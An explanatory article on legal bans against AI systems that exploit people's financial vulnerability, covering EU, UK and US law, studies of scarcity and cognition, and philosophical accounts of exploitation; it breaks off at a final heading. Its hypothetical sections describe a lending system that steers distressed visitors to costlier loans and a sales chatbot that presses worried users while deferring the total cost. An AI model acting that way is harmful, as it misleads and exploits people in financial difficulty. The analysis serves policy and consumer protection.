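# Bans on AI systems that exploit financial vulnerability: definitions, detection and enforcement

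## How AI systems reach people in financial difficulty

Several legal systems forbid businesses to profit in certain ways from a customer's poverty, debt or sudden shortage of money. Most of these rules apply to any seller, whatever tools they use, but a few recent ones explicitly mention AI systems or automated pricing. All these rules protect people with financial vulnerability, meaning a greater risk of harm in a transaction because of low income, debt, loss of income or lack of savings. One form of financial vulnerability is financial distress, in which a person is currently unable, or nearly unable, to pay their bills and debts. Exploitation broadly means gaining from someone's vulnerability in a way that wrongs or harms them, though each law defines it differently.

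A commercial AI system can affect a customer in financial difficulty by choosing who sees an offer and when, by setting the price or terms, or by persuading the person in conversation. A loan advertisement might appear the evening before rent is due. A website might quote one visitor a higher interest rate than another. A chatbot might respond to a worried question about repayments by giving the customer a reason to sign today. Shops, lenders and salespeople did all of this long before computers, but software makes the choice separately for each customer, at very low cost, and adjusts it as results come in.

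### Models, objectives and proxies

Most such systems rely on a predictive model, a mathematical function that takes a record about a person and returns an estimate, often a probability. To train one, a firm collects past cases with known outcomes, such as whether a visitor clicked. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the function until its estimates closely fit those outcomes. The trained model predicts what people with similar records tend to do, but need not include any explanation of why they do it.

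The firm also has to choose the system's objective, which is the quantity it should maximise. Common choices are clicks, accepted loans and profit. If the objective is accepted loans, a loan that ruins the borrower counts as much as one that helps. A profit objective accounts for losses from defaults, so it tends to steer the system away from people who will never repay, but it can also steer it towards people who stay in debt for years and keep paying interest.

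A proxy is a recorded feature, such as a postcode, that gives information about an unrecorded one. When the New York City Council voted in November 2026 to bar pricing based on personal data, it cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said the company's app charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. A low battery is a proxy for needing a ride right away. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation and adds that public evidence of such pricing is limited.

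### A lender that never asks about money

In a hypothetical case, an online short-term lender uses a model to decide which loan to show each visitor. The model receives the visitor's type of phone, postcode, time of day and browsing record, but no income or debt data. The lender trains the system to maximise accepted loans, and after some months it is showing the most expensive loan to people who turn out to be in financial distress.

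A lender's system can steer people in financial distress towards expensive loans without anyone at the lender intending it. Suppose the lender offers an expensive loan that pays out within minutes and a cheap one that pays out the next day. For a visitor with record *x*, a model estimates P(accept | *x*, loan), the probability that the visitor accepts a given loan, and the site shows whichever loan has the higher estimate. Suppose also that visitors who arrive after midnight on old phones, having just read about rent arrears, accept the expensive loan 30% of the time and the cheap one 20% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 3% and 12%. The site will then show the expensive loan to the night-time visitors and the cheap loan to the rest, because that produces the most acceptances. If distress is common among the night-time visitors, the system has sorted people by distress, even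 though no step in the calculation uses distress as an input.

The incentive to show night-time visitors the expensive loan is even stronger if the system maximises profit rather than acceptances. If the expensive loan earns the lender £60 on average, after defaults, and the cheap loan earns £20, then showing one of these visitors the expensive loan earns an average of 0.30 × £60 = £18, compared with 0.20 × £20 = £4 for the cheap one. A system maximising acceptances would switch these visitors to the cheap loan once fewer than 20% accepted the expensive one, but a system maximising profit would not switch until acceptance fell below about 7%.

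Twenty in every hundred night-time visitors would have taken the cheap loan if the site had shown it to them, so some of those who took the expensive one paid more than they had to. Others may have needed the money that night, for instance to stop an eviction, and for them speed was worth the extra cost. The case is hard to judge because the lender's data don't show which borrowers belong to which group.

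Inferred distress is financial distress that a model predicts or represents without having been given that information directly. Some kinds of ordinary data reveal it better than others.

The lender may have built the model or bought it. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the body that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it. If a software company sells the model to the lender, the company is a provider and the lender is a deployer. A lender that builds a model for its own use is both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies to both roles because it covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

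A sales chatbot can also adapt its pitch to the user. When someone types that they need the money before Friday, the chatbot might stress speed and leave the total cost until later if earlier conversations that went this way more often ended in a loan. The customer may state their distress directly, so the system has less need of proxies, and the pressure builds over several replies, whereas the website made a single choice. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a comparable example outside lending from the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, in which a therapeutic chatbot influences people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

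A lender can also use the same predictions to find existing customers who seem to be heading into trouble and offer them a payment break or smaller instalments. Regulators and researchers already model financial distress statistically. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, models how consumers move from a group it labels "At Risk" into one it labels "Distress". It finds that distress usually follows a period of instability, with rising balances or missed payments. It predicts how long a person will stay stable using survival analysis, a method for estimating the time until an event. *Detecting consumers' financial vulnerability using Open Banking data* (Medina-Olivares and Calabrese, 2023) used the bank records of 1,815 UK payday borrowers in 2017 and 2018 to fit a model in which each borrower moves between two hidden states with different intensities of borrowing.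 This model outperformed models with only one state.

A rule against predicting financial distress would stop firms from using such predictions to offer payment breaks as well as expensive loans. A ban on exploitation therefore has to depend on how the firm uses the prediction.

### Lists of people in trouble

Firms were buying predictions of this sort well before current AI. US direct-mail companies began to draw conclusions about households from their zip codes soon after the codes were introduced in 1963. *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), by the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, examined nine data brokers, companies that collect information about consumers and resell it. It reports that brokers were selling groups of consumers to marketers under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It", "Retiring on Empty: Singles" and "Credit Crunched: City Families".

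Some of the information in such products was what the brokers called "actual" data, such as a date of birth. The rest was "modeled", meaning that the broker had inferred it, such as an interest in golf from a subscription to a golf magazine. The credit bureau Experian sold a scoring product, ChoiceScore, that estimated how likely a person was to be "under-banked". According to its marketing material, these consumers spent nearly $11 billion a year on payday loans, check cashing and similar services, and included widows, recent graduates and military personnel. Experian suggested using the scores to find prospects for secured cards and prepaid debit cards, and to remove people unlikely to be approved. This was an older form of the lender's system, in which a person chose the list and the offer.

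The Senate Commerce Committee staff did not check whether buyers had used any of these lists harmfully, and they had no evidence that the nine companies were selling them for improper purposes. Some of the brokers' contracts restricted resale, and one ruled out payday lending. Three of the largest brokers, Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon, refused to name their customers, so the staff could not trace who used the lists. The staff's findings are good evidence that a market existed for lists of financially vulnerable people, but weak evidence of how much harm it caused.

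Two US enforcement cases give some evidence of how lists of people in financial difficulty are used. In 2011 the credit bureau Teletrack paid $1.8 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had sold lists of people who had applied for payday loans and similar credit. The buyers were mainly payday lenders and subprime car lenders. In 2012 the FTC alleged that Equifax, another credit bureau, had improperly sold more than 17,000 lists of people behind on their mortgages. Some of these lists reached firms that pitched debt relief. The charges in both cases depended largely on where the data came from, because US law closely restricts the use of credit reports for marketing. A broker who inferred a list of struggling families from magazine subscriptions and postcodes would have faced far fewer legal limits.

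### Credit limits that rise unasked

US credit card issuers use algorithms to raise credit limits when customers haven't asked for an increase. In *More Credit, More Debt*, Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026) studied who gets limit increases, using data that banks file with the Federal Reserve and that cover more than 70% of the US card market. About 12% of cards receive a higher limit each year, which adds about $160 billion of available credit, and banks initiate roughly 80% of the increases.

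Credit limit increases initiated by banks go disproportionately to people already paying interest. Each quarter, almost 4% of customers who carry a balance from month to month receive one, compared with 2% of those who always pay in full. Increases that customers request show no such gap, so a difference in demand probably doesn't explain it. After an increase, customers at first use a smaller share of their limit, but the share returns to its previous level within about six months. By then, their debt has grown by about 30% of the added credit.

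Profit explains the pattern fairly well, because customers who carry balances bring in most of the money card lenders make. But people whose carried debt is between 30% and 70% of their credit limit are the most likely to get an increase, and people closer to their limit get fewer. A lender guarding against default would behave this way, so the study shows that lenders target people in debt, but mostly not people on the verge of financial collapse.

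*Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025), the longer paper behind these findings, describes how issuers arrive at such rules. Many run large experiments in which they vary the rule for raising limits and keep the changes that raise profits. The paper likens this to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. It also presents an economic model in which some households struggle with self-control. The bank cannot observe this trait, only how people use their cards, so a carried balance serves as a proxy for it. Most of the increases go to the households that struggle. In the model, forbidding increases for customers who carry balances improves overall welfare by the equivalent of a 1.1% rise in consumption, although households without self-control problems lose slightly.

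Bord and colleagues never saw the banks' algorithms, and the welfare figure depends on their assumptions about self-control. More credit can also be useful, such as for covering a month without wages. Still, the study shows an automated system, aimed at profit, that directs more debt towards people who already have some. The researchers needed confidential regulatory data to detect this.

### The laws in outline

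A customer's consent may be little protection. In the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited and another* (2026), a recovering gambling addict complained that a betting company's profiling and personalised marketing had fuelled the addiction, which the company denied. The High Court in London had held the gambler's consent to the marketing ineffective because of the addiction. The appeal judges overturned that ruling. They held that consent depends on what a person does and communicates, and not on the person's state of mind, according to the law firm CMS's *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling against Sky Betting* (2026). By that standard a desperate borrower who ticks the box has probably consented, and protection has to come from limits on what the firm may do. The main ones are these:

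- The EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.
- The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids unfair practices towards consumers with or without AI. A regulation proposed on 11 November 2026 would repeal it and re-enact its substance, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.
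- US federal law forbids unfair practices in commerce generally and abusive ones in consumer finance.
- UK consumer law forbids unfair commercial practices, and the FCA's rules add duties for lenders.
- Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed broad laws on data-driven pricing in 2026, a year after New York passed a disclosure law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

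What exactly do these laws forbid if the short-term lender asked its system only to get more loans accepted? How could anyone tell whether the lender had broken them, when the system holds no figure for income or debt and each borrower sees only one offer?

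## Who counts as financially vulnerable

Under several of these laws, a court judging the lender would have to decide whether the people who got the expensive loan were vulnerable. Legislators, regulators and scholars define the word differently, and the definition affects who gets protection. It could include or exclude, for example, someone who lost a well-paid job last week, someone who has earned little for their whole working life but keeps to a budget and has never missed a bill, and a rich person who gambles compulsively.

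### Vulnerability as a group, a situation or a relation

On the group conception, people are vulnerable because they belong to a class that is harmed more often than others, such as children or people on low incomes. A firm can usually check membership in advance, without looking at the particular sale. If the class is people on low incomes, the low earner counts as vulnerable despite budgeting carefully. The person who has just lost a job doesn't, because last year's income was good. The gambler doesn't either, unless there is a separate class for addiction. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) reviews critics who call this approach stigmatising and patronising. The approach also fits these three people poorly, since the low earner may be the safest of them in an ordinary week.

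On the situational conception, a person's vulnerability changes with their circumstances and may last a few days or many years. Helberger and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and co-authors between dispositional vulnerability, which could become real under certain conditions, and occurrent vulnerability, which is already real. The person who lost a job has an occurrent vulnerability because they still owe rent but no longer receive a salary. The low earner has a dispositional vulnerability, which a broken boiler could make occurrent. The gambler may be vulnerable for some hours after a heavy loss but still has plenty of money, so this is not yet *financial* vulnerability, though it would become so after enough losses. The situational conception suits all three people better, but a firm will find it harder to apply because someone's status can change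 overnight.

Helberger and colleagues propose a relational conception of vulnerability, which they call digital vulnerability. They start from the philosopher Joel Anderson's definition, under which people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent events that would undermine what matters to them. In online markets, the worry is that a firm will change someone's choices in ways the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Online services can collect data on users continuously, test several versions of a page and give each user whichever works best. The longer someone uses a service, the more its operator can learn about them, and the harder it may become to leave.

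One example is the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, in which players hatch virtual eggs in incubators sold for a small fee. Niantic, then the game's publisher, could vary which creatures hatched, measure the effect on incubator sales, and then run a short event that combined popular creatures with discounted incubators. These tactics could work on players who weren't poor, young or ill.

On the relational conception, the same person can be vulnerable to one system and not to another. The gambler is highly vulnerable to a betting app that holds years of their bets, but is as vulnerable as anyone else to a furniture shop. The person who lost a job is vulnerable to a bank that can see the salary stop. The low earner who pays cash at a local market is barely exposed. Helberger and colleagues emphasise long relationships most, but the hypothetical lender's system needs only one visit because it has already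 learned from other customers.

### The average consumer and the exceptions in EU law

EU consumer law starts from a person who is not especially vulnerable. Under the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence is roughly the skill and care that an honest trader owes consumers. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges decide how such a person would typically react, and don't have to count how many real customers the practice affected.

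If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5(2)(b) replaces the average consumer with the average member of that group as the benchmark. The article doesn't restrict which groups count, so people in debt could qualify. Article 5(3) makes the same replacement, without mentioning targeting, when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers". The group must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader must have been reasonably able to foresee the effect.

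The choice of benchmark, whether the average consumer or the average member of a vulnerable group, can decide a case. Suppose a page offers "cash in ten minutes" in large type and puts the total cost one click away. The average consumer would probably click and compare. The average person facing eviction the next morning might not, so a judge could find the page unfair to that group even if it is fair to the general public.

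Article 5(3) does not mention poverty, debt or loss of income. Helberger and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether its list is complete. Recital 19 of the Directive, part of the explanatory preamble, puts "such as" before a similar list, which suggests that the items are only examples, but the article has no such words. The hypothetical lender would also dispute that its night-time borrowers are "clearly identifiable", since its records link them only by a pattern of phones, postcodes and browsing.

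*Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025) describes Article 5(3) as an important corrective to the average-consumer standard, but Helberger and colleagues consider its practical role extremely limited. Under the Directive, marketing to vulnerable people is not unfair in itself, and their vulnerability only changes whose reactions the judge considers, without imposing extra duties on the seller.

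In 2016 the European Commission adopted a broader description of vulnerability, which Helberger and colleagues reproduce. It includes a person's situation and the market environment among the causes of vulnerability, and a higher risk of bad outcomes or poorer access to suitable products among the signs. That would cover someone who lost a job, but the description is in a policy document, which cannot change Article 5(3).

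The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Directive, would rewrite the article. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new Article 5(3) would cover disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The added phrase comes from Article 9(c) of the current Directive, which courts use to decide whether a sales practice is aggressive, and which applies only if the trader knows of the misfortune. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from characteristics such as age. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

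Even under the new wording, a consumer's circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair their judgment, so poverty alone would not be enough. The phrase "specific social or economic situation" in the EU AI Act's ban contains no such condition.

### The FCA's four drivers

UK financial regulation uses a much wider definition. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk on which everyone has a place, and groups the characteristics that raise the risk under four drivers:

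- **Health:** conditions that affect daily tasks, including mental illness and addiction.
- **Life events:** for example bereavement, the end of a relationship or an income shock.
- **Resilience:** a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, for instance because of heavy debts, low savings, or an income that is erratic or smaller than the person's outgoings.
- **Capability:** little knowledge of financial matters or confidence with money, or poor literacy or digital skills.

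The EU and UK definitions give different results for the three people. The answers below are based on the wording of each text, and a court or regulator could disagree with some of them.

| Person | Article 5(3) today | Proposed Article 5(3) | FCA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a salaried job last week | Probably not, as job loss is not on the list | Yes, if the shock impairs judgment | Yes, through an income shock |
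| Low earner who budgets well | No | Probably not, as judgment is sound | Yes, if savings are low |
| Rich compulsive gambler | Possibly, as a mental infirmity | Probably | Yes, through addiction |

Both versions of Article 5(3) protect a rich gambler more readily than a careful low earner. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people with impaired judgment, but is harder to defend if it is to protect people who cannot afford a loss.

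### Does a lack of money impair decisions?

If the proposed Article 5(3) becomes law, lawyers for people in financial distress will probably argue that a shortage of money impairs judgment. The best-known evidence for this is two studies in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013).

Behavioral Scientist's *The Cognitive Burden of Poverty* describes the first study, in which researchers gave shoppers at a New Jersey mall four imaginary money problems, such as how to handle a car repair. Some shoppers got problems involving small sums, such as a repair costing $150, and others got large sums, such as $1,500 for the repair. The shoppers then took two cognitive tests, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person has to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The large sums lowered the scores of poorer shoppers but not those of richer ones.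 Since no real money was at stake, the researchers concluded that the questions had brought real worries to mind, which left less attention for the tests.

For the second study, the researchers tested about 460 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, before and after the harvest. The farmers receive their income once a year, after the harvest, so money was short at the first test. The same farmers did worse before the harvest, so lasting differences between rich and poor people could not explain the gap. Live Science's *Poverty Saps the Brain's Mental Reserves* puts the effect across the two studies at 9 to 13 IQ points and compares it to losing a night's sleep.

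Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten challenged the mall result in a 2013 comment in *Science*. The original analysis had split shoppers into a richer and a poorer half. When Wicherts and Zand Scholten used each person's actual income instead, they did not find that the large sums affected poorer people more. They suggested that money worries might also impair performance in people who aren't poor. That would weaken the case for treating low income as a mark of poor judgment, but it would fit the situational conception, because someone on a good salary can have serious money worries too.

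Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested the effects of a temporary shortage of money more directly by randomly assigning low-income US households to take an online survey before or after payday. The two groups did about equally well on cognitive tests, made decisions of similar quality and were similarly willing to take risks. But people surveyed before payday were more inclined to choose a smaller sum of money soon over a larger one later. They were no more impatient when choosing when to do a tedious task. If a shortage of money made people more impatient in general, it should have affected both kinds of choice. The simpler explanation is that people surveyed before payday preferred the earlier payment because they were short of cash.

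Workers a few days before payday are much less short of money than farmers at the end of a farming year, so the payday result does not refute the harvest study. But the result does make it risky to assume that every borrower with an empty account is thinking badly.

O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 published studies in which experimenters had prompted people to think about having too little. Some results replicated strongly and others clearly did not. Their work is more relevant to brief reminders of scarcity, like the imaginary car repair, than to an actual loss of income.

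These studies suggest that acute money worries may sometimes lower performance on cognitive tests. They give little support to the idea that people on low incomes generally make poor decisions, and none measured whether a lower test score leads someone to pick a worse loan. A claimant relying on the proposed Article 5(3) would do better to show how the misfortune affected the borrowers in question than to rest a case on the IQ figure.

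### Fewer alternatives and costlier mistakes

People short of money can face a higher risk of harm even if their judgment is perfect. The consumer lawyer Peter Cartwright, whose categories Helberger and colleagues cite, distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability. The Directive focuses on informational vulnerability, but supply vulnerability (a lack of alternatives) and impact vulnerability (how badly a poor outcome hurts) apply directly to financial distress.

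The FCA cites 2014 research that distinguishes "survival borrowers" from "lifestyle borrowers". Survival borrowers often feel they have no option but to borrow because their income is too low. They favour catalogue credit and home credit, which are easy to get and have low weekly payments. Lifestyle borrowers use the same products for larger purchases or one-off events, and generally have enough income for daily expenses. A record showing only that someone took out home credit would not distinguish the two groups. Because survival borrowers have fewer alternatives, a lender could raise its prices much further for them before they went elsewhere.

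The same financial mistake can cost some people more than others. Suppose two equally careful borrowers each have a one in ten chance of choosing a loan that costs £60 more than necessary. The first has savings and would lose only the £60, so the expected loss is 0.1 × £60 = £6. The second has no savings, so the extra cost would lead to a missed bill and a further £90 in charges. That borrower's expected loss is 0.1 × £150 = £15, two and a half times as much.

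The Financial Inclusion Centre (2020) argues that market conditions matter at least as much as personal traits in turning potential vulnerability into actual harm. A low earner in a town with a good credit union can borrow cheaply, while someone with the same income elsewhere may have access only to an expensive lender.

The FCA's resilience driver covers much of this, since it includes low savings and heavy debts regardless of a person's judgment. The proposed Article 5(3) mostly doesn't cover it, since a borrower who fully understood an expensive loan, but took it because no other lender would pay out before morning, would have trouble showing that their judgment was impaired.

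### The objection that everyone becomes vulnerable

Broad definitions can cover most of the population. The FCA found that 46% of UK adults, about 24.1 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020. The share had risen to 53% by October, during the pandemic. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) finds that most, if not all, consumers may experience vulnerability online.

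Industry groups object that firms could not apply such an elastic category. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by the data policy think tank CIPL, argues that vulnerability is subjective and changes over time, so a firm trying to avoid exploiting it would have to keep inferring who was addicted, ill or short of money. CIPL would prefer lawmakers to define unfair conduct more precisely. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, reports similar worries from a roundtable CCIA held in Brussels in September, where many participants saw a conflict with the data protection principle that firms should collect no more personal data than they need.

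Some academic critics also object to universal definitions. The political theorist Alyson Cole, whom Helberger and colleagues quote, argues that a concept of vulnerability that covers everyone can obscure the needs of the people who are worst off. For example, a rule that treats a rich gamer and an evicted tenant alike may do little for the tenant.

Helberger and colleagues argue that anyone can become vulnerable to a system that learns what works on them, but that people don't all face the same risk or suffer the same harm. The FCA also accepts that many people with a characteristic of vulnerability will come to no harm. Its guidance shows that firms can apply a broad definition without keeping a file on each person. They have to understand which characteristics are common among their customers, design products with them in mind and make it easy for people to disclose a problem. A broad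 definition has few drawbacks when it leads firms to design products more carefully, but it would have far more if every sale to someone in the category risked a fine.

The privacy objection is partly valid against a rule that would require firms to identify each vulnerable customer. The proposed Digital Fairness Act partly addresses it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Act's articles on personalised advertising and pricing do not require traders to process extra personal data to identify vulnerable people. The objection is much weaker for a firm like the hypothetical lender, whose system already treats people in distress differently.

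Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace the problem to the imbalance of power and information between traders and consumers. They want the law to treat exploiting that imbalance as a breach of professional diligence, which would make it less important to decide which customers belong to a vulnerable group. To that extent they agree with CIPL that the law should concentrate on what firms do. But they would also require traders to show that their designs do not exploit consumers, because unfair practices can be hidden in a system's architecture. For the lender's customers, that requirement could matter more than any definition of vulnerability, since only the lender has records of what it offered everyone else.

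## When using a vulnerability is exploitation

A baker profits from customers' hunger and a locksmith from people who have lost their keys, yet few people would call either an exploiter. So a court that has found the lender's night-time borrowers vulnerable still needs a way to tell exploitation from ordinary trade. *Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. Most philosophers accept a similar definition but disagree about what makes an advantage unfair.

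### Unfair advantage

A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker might otherwise have died, so both sides gain from the sale. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. The hiker is better off than with no sale, but worse off than if the price had been fair.

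Whether the two sides share the gains equally is a poor test of fairness, because the desperate side can count as the exploiter. If the hiker in the desert values survival at $1 million and the water cost the seller almost nothing, the sale creates gains of about $1 million. The hiker keeps 99.9% of them, so by this test the hiker is exploiting the seller. Likewise, a desperate borrower who pays a £100 fee to avoid losing £2,000 in an eviction gains £1,900, far more than the lender does.

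Wertheimer instead compared the price with what the item would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side was under undue pressure and both were fully informed. Water would be cheap there, so nearly all of the $1,000 comes from the hiker's predicament. John Locke made a similar distinction in 1661. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a well-supplied one, because that was the going price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. A lender that raises its rates for everyone during a credit shortage resembles the corn merchant, while one that raises them only for a visitor who seems desperate resembles the anchor seller.

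Wertheimer's critics reply that a fair price can reflect some pressure. People who have left their lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and charging them more seems fair, but charging a drowning person $100,000 for a rescue does not. Whether a price is fair seems to depend on how strong the pressure is and where it came from.

The political theorist Robert Goodin described exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and as a breach of the duty to protect vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. Hillel Steiner, by contrast, counts a deal as exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible. On Steiner's account, a lender could profit freely from someone who was short of money through bad luck, but not from someone whose employer had stolen their wages. Goodin's view is easier to turn into law, because a lender that knows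 only a phone model and a postcode can't tell why a borrower is short of money. But Benjamin Ferguson argues that if sellers can't take advantage of anyone in trouble, people have less reason to stay out of trouble. A compromise is to let sellers profit from self-inflicted trouble up to a limit.

Matt Zwolinski, who defends some deals that others condemn, also judges exploitation more by a deal's terms than by the history behind it. In his view, a rescuer who demands a stranded person's entire wealth exploits them, even if their own poor planning left them stranded. A contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down profits from an injustice but doesn't exploit anyone.

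Ferguson adds that a deal is exploitative only if the person who gains unfairly believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. The reason is that unfair deals are common, and often neither side can tell who is gaining too much. This condition makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it is less obviously needed in a rule meant to protect borrowers, who lose the same amount whether or not anyone at the lender has noticed the unfairness.

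### Manipulation, discrimination and refusal to serve

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, treats manipulation as hidden influence that targets weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The water seller in the desert hides nothing, and so exploits the hiker without manipulating them. A fitness app that secretly times its reminders for moments when users feel guilty may manipulate them without taking any unfair gain. The hypothetical lender may be both manipulating and exploiting its night-time visitors, since they don't know that other people see a cheaper loan, and some of them pay more as a result. Telling them about the cheaper loan would probably solve most of the problem, but disclosure wouldn't help the hiker, who already knows the price is outrageous and has nobody else to buy from.

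The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "discrimination" to mean wrongly depriving someone of an opportunity because of an irrelevant characteristic. An employer who rejects an applicant because of their race wrongs the applicant but takes nothing from them, so this isn't exploitation. Similarly, a lender that refuses everyone in a poor postcode may be discriminating, but it makes no money from the people it turns away. A firm could therefore avoid every charge of exploitation by refusing to serve poor people.

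Economists use "price discrimination" neutrally, to mean charging customers different prices for the same thing when they cost the same to serve. Sellers usually charge more to people who are willing to pay more, and people can be willing for different reasons. A higher air fare takes advantage of a vulnerability when the passenger is flying to a funeral and can't wait for a cheaper flight, but not when the passenger is a business traveller whose employer covers the bill.

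### The argument for a ban

These accounts support an argument with four premises:

1. The firm selects a person because they are less able than others to refuse.
2. The firm gives that person worse terms than a fair baseline.
3. The firm gains from the difference.
4. Gains of this kind are wrong even if the person agrees to the deal.

Three practices help show which cases the argument covers: an expensive loan priced to the borrower's true risk of default, a discount for low earners, and a loan offer timed for the day before payday.

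A lender that prices purely by risk would charge a rich person with the same risk the same fee, so it isn't selecting people who can't refuse. A shop that gives low earners a discount does select them by income, but because they would otherwise not buy. The payday offer is harder to classify. People are short of cash the day before payday and, as Carvalho and colleagues found, keener to have money soon. The lender may have chosen the day for that reason, or simply because that is when people want small loans.

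We can calculate whether a loan's terms are worse than a fair baseline. Suppose a lender advances £200 for a month and needs £14 per loan to cover administration, funding and a normal profit. If a fraction *p* of borrowers repay nothing, the fee *f* it needs is given by (1 − *p*)(200 + *f*) = 214. The fee is about £18 if 2% of borrowers default and about £52 if 15% do. Both fees meet Wertheimer's standard, because a competitive market would produce them. But if the lender charges the riskier group £80 because they are desperate and nobody else will lend to them, they pay £28 more than the fair baseline.

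A high annual interest rate is weak evidence of exploitation, especially on a small loan. Most of the cost of making a loan doesn't depend on its size, so a lender has to charge a higher rate on a small loan to break even. *Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) cites an estimate that a US lender charging 36% a year needs to lend about $2,900 to break even.

The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder reject the market as a baseline. They hold that a deal is fair only if the other person gains enough from it to meet their basic needs, and a £52 fee could fail that test. However, their standard is hard to apply to single purchases, because nobody knows what price for one apple would meet the fruit seller's basic needs.

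The discount for low earners gives them better terms than other customers get, unless it is a cheap first loan that leads to expensive renewals. The timing of the payday offer doesn't make the terms worse if the lender shows a person the same loan at the same price all month, but it does if a cheaper loan disappears from the page whenever that person's money runs low.

Under the third premise, the firm must gain from the worse terms themselves. Under risk-based pricing, the higher fee only replaces money lost to defaults. The discount may increase the shop's profit, but through extra sales and not at the low earners' expense. A payday offer on unchanged terms is similar. The hypothetical lender earned £40 more on the expensive loan than on the cheap one after defaults. Unless paying out within minutes costs about £40 more than paying out the next day, the lender is profiting from the difference.

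The fourth premise, about agreement, matters only for a payday offer on worse terms, because the other two practices fail an earlier premise. A borrower's consent shows that the deal looked better to them than their alternatives. When those alternatives are terrible, as they are for the hiker, who also consents, this is little evidence that the deal is fair. But Wertheimer distinguished how wrong a deal is from whether anyone else should stop it. Even if all four premises are true, justifying a ban requires the further premise that it would not leave vulnerable people worse off.

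### Removing the least bad option

Banning the sale of water for $1,000 doesn't bring the hiker any water. Philosophers discuss this problem as the non-worseness claim, which holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone if you have a right to leave them alone, you both benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers. If the claim is right, people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster seem no worse than people who stay at home, whom hardly anyone blames, because the sellers do more for the victims. By the same reasoning, a lender that charges a desperate borrower £80 does more for them than a bank that won't lend to them.

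Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. One could also accept it and conclude that the people who stay at home deserve more blame than they get. But for a lawmaker, what lenders would do after a ban matters more.

Wertheimer pointed out that a seller with a monopoly might respond to a ban on exorbitant prices by charging reasonable ones. In the £200 example, a rule against the extra £28 would still let the lender make a normal profit at £52, so the lender would have reason to keep lending. Under a £40 cap, the lender would lose money on each of these borrowers and would probably turn them away. In a highly competitive market, the price would already be close to £52, so there would be no excess to remove.

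A ban can also help people who don't know that a better deal exists, such as the night-time visitors who would have taken the lender's cheap loan if the site had shown it to them. The cheap loan was their least bad option, but the lender hid it from them.

The non-worseness claim also assumes that the transaction harms nobody else. Melzer (2018), in *Spillovers from Costly Credit*, found that low-income households with payday lenders nearby used more food assistance and fell behind on child support more often than similar households without them, so taxpayers and children bore some of the cost.

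Allen Wood warned that preventing exploitation can condemn people to something worse, and suggested redistribution as another remedy. A government that gave people in distress a grant or a cheap loan would make them much harder to exploit. But where no such help exists, a lawmaker needs to know what happens to people who lose access to expensive credit.

### What happens when people can't get payday loans

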